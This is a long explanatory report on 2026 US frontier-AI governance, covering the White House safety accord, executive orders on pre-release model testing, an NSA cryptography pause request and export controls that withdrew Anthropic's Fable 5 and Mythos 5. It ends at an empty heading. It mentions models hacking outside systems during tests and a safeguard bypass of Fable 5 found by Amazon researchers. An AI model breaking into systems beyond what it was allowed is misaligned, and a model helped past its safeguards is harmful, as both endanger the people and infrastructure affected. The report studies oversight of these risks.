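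On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Despite the term "super intelligence," the accord does not deal only with machines that surpass people, because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence," according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, while OpenAI was represented by its president, Greg Brockman, according to a report by the Indian news agency ANI in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

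Later reports use other names for one of these companies. Martinez (2026) calls it SpaceXAI in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*, and reports from December call it SpaceX. All these names refer to the same AI business, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. There are therefore still six signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier sets of promises, are not among them.

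The text is about a page long. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it does not define "frontier models" or set a compute threshold. The companies agreed only that they "should" set up four layers of controls and audits, though some reports describe these as mandatory. The arrangement resembles how banks control risk, with one group managing the risk, others checking that group, and directors overseeing them all.

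The first layer consists of internal controls. Companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This layer covers training as well as deployment, which is a strength because the summer's break-ins happened during tests, when rules that begin at public release would not have applied. But the accord does not define the "robust" controls it calls for, and it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. It also does not name bias, privacy or watermarks, all of which the 2023 promises covered.

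Under the second layer, each company must "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. This power matters because many companies have safety staff whose managers may not listen to them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 promises, only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources.

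The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended," and in effect the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer decides to check one in every thousand of its agents' actions for signs of hacking. An auditor could truthfully report that the system works as intended, even if a competent outsider would want every action checked. The auditor's role under the accord doesn't include judging whether the controls are strong enough or whether the model is safe to release. The company also finds its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

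The last layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. A worried auditor can therefore go above the managers whose work is in question. Independent directors normally do not work for the company, but their independence is limited when one person controls the shareholder vote. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

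Finally, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, but the agreement does not require anyone from outside the industry to attend.

### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines and no one to follow it up. On the day it was signed, Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. A few days later, he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

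On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. The first two columns below follow the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The third column covers what someone outside the company could find out.

| Deadline | What each company has promised | What an outsider could check |
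|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, if the company announces it; hardly its real authority |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and reputation, if the company gives the name |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement, and later whether the company keeps to it |
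| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | That the meeting took place, if the company reports it |

The dates are an improvement because a company that has no auditor on January 1 will have missed a definite target, and a journalist can ask it why. The roadmap may prove the most useful item because it is the only one the companies have to announce, and outsiders can later hold a company to its published timeline.

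Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company faces no penalty under the accord if it misses a date. The task force negotiated the schedule, but neither it nor any other agency is responsible for enforcing the accord. The companies don't have to publish what their auditors find, and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline. The board meeting is only an aim, and the first board reviews will probably rest on the company's own account of itself, because an auditor who starts work at the end of December is unlikely to complete a serious examination by the end of January.

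The companies still run a risk if they ignore the dates. The administration showed in June what it can do to a developer, and it runs a separate voluntary framework for testing models before release, in which the same companies have reasons to stay on good terms with officials. Such pressure can work quickly, but it is unpredictable, since officials may press one company hard and forgive another. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. There is no evidence that the gift has won OpenAI any leniency under the accord, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because there is no published standard for a breach.

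### Promises as a substitute for law, or a first draft

Critics of voluntary commitments complain that companies assess their own compliance. This criticism fits the 2026 accord fairly well, since a developer designs its own controls, picks the internal and external reviewers who check them, and decides how much to tell the public. The Seoul commitments had a similar weakness because they let companies set their own risk thresholds. The 2023 commitments didn't require companies to submit their work for assessment, and university researchers didn't publish a full set of scores until two years later.

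Defenders correctly reply that companies can make commitments while legislators are still arguing. The accord came less than four weeks after Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, and the bill is still nowhere near becoming law. Companies can also try out a practice before it becomes compulsory, which helps when nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation but adds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

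Voluntary commitments can also prepare the way for laws. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its four layers into laws or regulations. California's law on frontier models already requires the kind of safety framework that developers had promised in Seoul. This requirement was easier to impose because companies had already written such documents, and they could not as easily call it impossible when several of them already met it.

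The federal record is less encouraging. The 2023 promises were meant to fill the gap until regulation came, but more than three years later Congress has passed none that covers the same ground. A promise may make a law less likely by giving officials a reason to wait. On the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The people closest to the accord disagree about its purpose. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start," according to Basu. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and credited the president.

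The evidence on compliance suggests that voluntary commitments can work quickly, as their defenders argue, but are unreliable, as their critics argue. Companies have mostly done what was easy or good for business, such as describing what their models can do. They have given much less evidence that they secure their model weights, and the best-known promise to pause lasted less than three years. Governments can reasonably use voluntary commitments to get a practice started, but they shouldn't rely on them to restrain a company when restraint would mean losing ground to a rival.

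A small addition, a follow-up report from each company, would make the accord easier to judge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish such a report six months after signing a commitment, describing what they have done on each point and what they would have done anyway. For the accord, the report would be due on March 29, 2027. None of the six companies has promised one.

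## Executive orders and government testing before release

A president who wants more than promises from AI companies can sign an executive order without waiting for Congress. Orders work best on the government itself, since agencies must follow the president's lawful instructions about what to test, buy, study or enforce. In a December 2025 order, for example, Trump told federal officials to challenge state AI laws. Binding a private company is harder, because the order must rest on a constitutional or statutory power.

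Harry Truman ran into this limit in 1952, during the Korean War, when the Supreme Court struck down his order seizing the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress can also pass a law to override an order that rests on powers it delegated, according to the National Constitution Center. And a president cannot use an order to draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

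A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature but cannot reverse everything agencies have done under it. Published studies remain available, and companies can't take back information they have handed over. If an agency has issued a final rule, the new administration usually has to go through notice and comment again to repeal it. Biden's order on AI was easy to undo because his officials had not issued a final rule under it.

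### Biden's order and the duty to report

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act to place demands on frontier developers. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, describes the act as a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defense. Under the act, the president can require companies to provide information for studies of whether American industry can support the military. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was training the underlying models and how reliable and secure those models were. The power to gather this information doesn't let the department forbid a release.

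The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to submit the results of their red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Developers did not have to wait for a government response before training or releasing a model.

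Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. At that speed a cluster would reach the threshold for models in less than two weeks:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs might achieve half the theoretical speed and so take about 23 days. The rule on clusters thus covered hardware that could train a reportable model in under a month.

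The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due in the first 90 days. Nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electric grid. The Commerce Department had also drafted a rule that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained the most powerful models.

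In September 2024 the department proposed to make the survey permanent. Developers would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Willful refusal to answer is a crime under the Defense Production Act, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the reports together would take 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one employee's time at each.

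Biden left office without a final rule, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back, January 20, 2025. Agencies had already finished many of the order's reports and recommendations, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected these to stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The continuing duty to report ended with the order, around the time that developers began to cross the reporting threshold. It had restrained almost nobody until then, since the department believed that all or nearly all models in use were below the threshold.

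### Claude Mythos Preview

For more than a year after the revocation, the Trump administration concentrated on removing obstacles to AI. That changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company withheld the model from the public because tests had shown that it could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. It gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could fix their software first. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

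Earlier warnings about AI had mostly been forecasts, but Mythos Preview was a working tool with obvious military uses. A private company was deciding which organizations could use it to protect themselves, and the next developer with a similar model might sell it to everyone. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, cites the model as part of the motivation for the order that followed.

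The government also wanted to use the model, even though the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, was using Mythos Preview in April, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) adds that the administration had talked with Amodei the week before about working together.

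By early May some officials favored independent testing of AI models under government supervision before sale, similar to the system for new medicines. Lyons (2026) drew the opposite lesson from Mythos Preview in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, arguing that Anthropic had found the danger in its own tests and dealt with it without a government mandate. That description is fair, but it is little evidence of what a company with weaker tests or a greater need for revenue would do with a similar model.

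The White House settled on a voluntary review. A draft order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump dropped this draft on May 21, hours before the signing and reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The version he signed in private on June 2 allows up to 30 days. A developer that releases a model every three months could have had one under review almost all the time under the draft, compared with about a third of the time under the signed order.

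Little else changed. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, called the revised version "practically the same document" and thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger dispute.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the review. The review begins with a benchmark, a set of classified tests of a model's ability in cyber operations. Several agencies had 60 days to develop the tests and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model." The tests measure a dangerous ability more directly than a compute threshold does, but testers need a model to examine, and a company cannot work out beforehand whether its model will be covered.

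The director of the NSA makes the designation after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers this significant because it puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian standards body, in charge of judging commercial products. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still developing the model.

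Once a model has the designation, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners." The order doesn't mention a public release date, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on October 1. The government could have it from September 1, and the public might get it in November, the following year or never. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), published by the national security law website Just Security, warns that a designated model could stay within a small circle indefinitely if the developer and the government agreed.

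The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to strengthen critical infrastructure, and another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for help. The order does not define "trusted partner" or specify how long early access lasts.

Finally, under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part without violating the order. But the clause limits only what officials may do under that section. It doesn't affect their other powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. A company also can't enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

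| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the company's part | Defense Production Act | No statute named; companies take part voluntarily |
| Trigger | Training computation or cluster size, both public | Result on a classified cyber benchmark |
| What the developer provides | Plans, security measures and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
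| If the developer refuses | Possible fine or prison | No penalty in the order |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force |

Biden's order required companies to send the government documents about their models. Under Trump's order, the government asks for access to the models themselves, but companies can refuse. Access is more useful because testers can learn much more from a model than from its developer's description.

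### The secret framework and the tests

In early August, officials presented the finished framework to invited companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The officials refused to publish the framework, although The Next Web reports that the document is not classified. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details. Three months later, the White House was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

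Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who attended the August briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Tests of an unfinished model may miss what later training adds.

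The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This weakens the program because nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release would be most valuable for these models. The exclusion does protect academic researchers and small companies that depend on open models, and American officials could not have made foreign developers take part anyway.

The review also seems to have grown beyond the order, whose benchmark covers only cyber operations. Officials told executives in August that the government would also check whether new models could help make biological weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It is unclear how quickly any of this began. Defense One (2026) found in August that an NSA official's comments did not establish that the program was fully operating or that companies had submitted models through it.

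The Commerce Department had been testing models for longer. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The agreements gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The three companies agreed to supply versions with few or no safeguards, so that testers could see what a model can do even if the public version would refuse.

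CAISI used to publish some of its results. It compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models using its own programming test and nine public benchmarks in areas such as cybersecurity, mathematics and science. In June, officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Gizmodo. Testing continued, Catenaa reported, but the results now go to other parts of the government.

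In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published December 6, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," but does not identify them. If these reports are accurate, the review has worked at least partly like a licensing system, despite the clause disclaiming one.

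### The request to pause cryptography research

In December the public learned of an attempt to restrain research well before any release. Encryption protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve without a key. A new mathematical shortcut could let an attacker read the messages without the key.

Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics, according to VandeHei. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The New York Times revealed the request on December 3, some weeks after the NSA made it,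 according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) replied indirectly in a joint statement on December 5. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly, had restricted access to the findings and had not published their methods. They did not mention a request to pause or say they had paused, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

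On December 8 the NSA responded to the reports by denying that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). So the exact request remains in dispute, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

A pause would help if it gave banks and governments time to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone could attack it. But a pause also delays finding out which systems need replacing, and it doesn't bind laboratories in other countries. The companies now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before, which suggests how much work remains. Restricting the findings while warning the public, as the NSA did on December 2 when it urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, seems better than a general halt to the research.

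This episode also shows that informal government influence can extend to what a company studies. Neither executive order gives the NSA authority over that, and no known law required the companies to agree.

### Security and secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep some of their testing confidential. A benchmark becomes less useful once developers can train their models on its questions, and a published list of successful attacks would help criminals. A company is also more willing to share an unreleased model, especially one without safeguards, if it trusts the government to protect the model from rivals and spies. Early access can help defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

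These reasons do not justify hiding the whole framework. The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that officials should withhold details that could help an attacker but sees no justification for concealing relatively safe information, such as the definition of a covered model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The secrecy may also make the program less effective. Semafor reported concern within the industry that companies that missed the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

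The lack of a statute makes the process harder to challenge. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block compulsory review because the order cites no law that authorizes it. Officials avoid that risk by calling the review voluntary. A developer that delays a model after a call from a worried official has received no formal order and may have nothing to challenge in court.

Favoritism is a danger because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can repair its software, and perhaps build new products, before they do. The order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other outside group, so the leading companies helped write rules that may affect their smaller rivals. The Brennan Center also mentions developers' donations to Trump, which raise the same doubt here as under the September accord because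 outsiders don't know the criteria or the list of partners.

Lyons shares the worry that compliance costs fall hardest on startups, though the framework apparently leaves out many companies with less advanced models. The Brennan Center, by contrast, worries that 30 days may be too short. Testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is, and repairs take time even when they agree. The order does not specify what happens if the period ends before they have finished. The government may also lack the staff to run the tests, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible, has lost a third of its workforce.

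Lyons objects, more basically, that nobody can certify a language model as safe in the way that regulators approve a drug, because a drug has fixed chemical properties, while people can use a model in an almost unlimited number of ways. This is a strong argument against government certification but a weaker one against testing for particular dangers. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, testers know it has that ability, whatever else it can do. A model that fails to break in may still be dangerous, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

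The government could answer many of its critics by publishing the definition of a covered model, the number of models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took, and how often it asked a company to hold a model back. None of this would reveal the test questions. Without this information, the public has only VandeHei's report of "several" models that the administration rejected or pulled back, and no way to tell whether those decisions prevented serious attacks or merely delayed useful products.

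## Export controls used to withdraw a model

Export controls require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. American officials had applied these controls to AI mostly by restricting sales of advanced chips. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them against finished models that customers used over the internet, and Anthropic shut off its two most capable models for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

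### From the release to the recall

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it to a small number of trusted organizations that defend software against attack. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to block requests for help with hacking. The government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to a person close to the company in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn.

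Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to provide either model to any "foreign person," wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations and set no end date, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

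Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and includes foreign companies. The order therefore applied to a bank in London, a Canadian student in Boston and foreign engineers on Anthropic's own staff. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide and left its other models running.

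Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a dozen questions, including what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

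On June 26 Lutnick partly eased the order, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could control who used it.

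Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters.

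### The disputed weakness

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest early account of the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

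Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, but he gave no facts to support this. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the concerns, and that he said the department's AI testing center makes such assessments.

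From the first evening, Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic's published timeline does not mention the request that Sacks says the company refused.

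Anthropic has the stronger case on the demonstration itself. It named the weaker models that matched Fable 5, and the government has not published a rebuttal. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and Amazon had little reason to exaggerate a problem that would hurt Anthropic, because it is a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing power.

Officials may have worried more about what the next bypass might produce than about what this one had. Anthropic calls a bypass narrow if it unlocks one kind of behavior and universal if it unlocks a wide range. Testers had found no universal bypass of Fable 5, but Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. A government that waits until then may act too late. But if, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can make safeguards perfect, recalling every model with a narrow bypass would leave none in use. Reddie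 agrees that perfect safeguards are out of reach.

Anthropic and officials lacked an agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find the method. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on added ability. Officials might have scored it differently, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

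Anthropic also trained a new safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but the safeguard makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### The "is informed" letter and the deemed export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian items that also have military uses. The department does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. Ordinarily, a company can check these regulations to see whether it needs a license for a product. The bureau can also privately notify a single company that it now needs one, using what is called an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice and comment.

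Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had been used so broadly. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter beforehand. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licenses, but the bureau can impose a license requirement without them.

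Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The four House members asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for its use.

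The other ground is a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. But the regulation's text is about particular countries, while the order treated a hospital in Norway the same way as a Russian spy agency. A defender could reply that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian agency can hide behind a Norwegian internet address. That is a practical argument for a wide ban, but it doesn't change what the regulation covers.

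The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. For example, a company that shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle has exported it to India. The rule makes sense for knowledge that people can take home with them, but someone who only uses Fable 5 learns very little about how it works.

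An export control is also an odd remedy for a broken safeguard. The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve a criminal in Ohio, who could exploit the same weakness as one in Moscow.

### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

A user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and gets an answer. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the law counts as the export: the model's weights, the answer, or the use of the model.

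Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving a foreign person access to the weights is probably a release of technology. But the user in Toronto never receives the weights, so a control on them alone would not have affected Anthropic's customers. It would have restricted only the company's foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers it needed to repair the safeguard. Lutnick's letter covered more than the weights. The Biden administration had written a rule to control model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, and Mayer Brown notes that even that rule did not treat a whole model as the controlled item.

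Rozenshtein's most original argument relies on the regulations' definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Some equipment and software for cyberattacks is on the control list. If Fable 5 explained how to build such software, the explanation could itself be controlled technology, and sending it to a foreign user would be an export. This argument avoids the problem with the weights because the user does receive the model's output.

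The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter placed the license requirement on the two models, did not mention individual outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help to develop. It also argues that the dangerous answers do not yet exist when a user is only given access. The bureau has previously said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

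Even without those objections, the argument would support a narrower order than the one Anthropic received. Some of the model's answers, such as a soup recipe, are not controlled technology, so the government would have grounds to stop only the answers that are, as Rozenshtein recognizes. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to do that. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards did not work, which depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass.

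The order as written therefore depended on the broadest theory, under which using the model is itself an export. This theory has the most evidence against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied for years on these opinions, which are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the government lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

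The government's best answer is that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, through distillation. A foreign laboratory that sends Fable 5 millions of questions can use the replies to copy some of its abilities, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly can't. A determined engineer can work backward from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a controlled release.

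The essay also considers whether the administration could have used the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services for Russia. But Congress has barred those sanctions from restricting "informational materials," a category that may include what a model writes.

On these arguments, Commerce can probably control who handles Fable 5's weights and might be able to control some dangerous answers. Its claim to control every foreign person's use of the model looks weak.

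On June 23, Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington, DC, over the order. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the judge never ruled on those arguments. The government can use the same legal theory again, and another short ban may end before a court decides whether it was legal.

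### OpenAI's restricted preview

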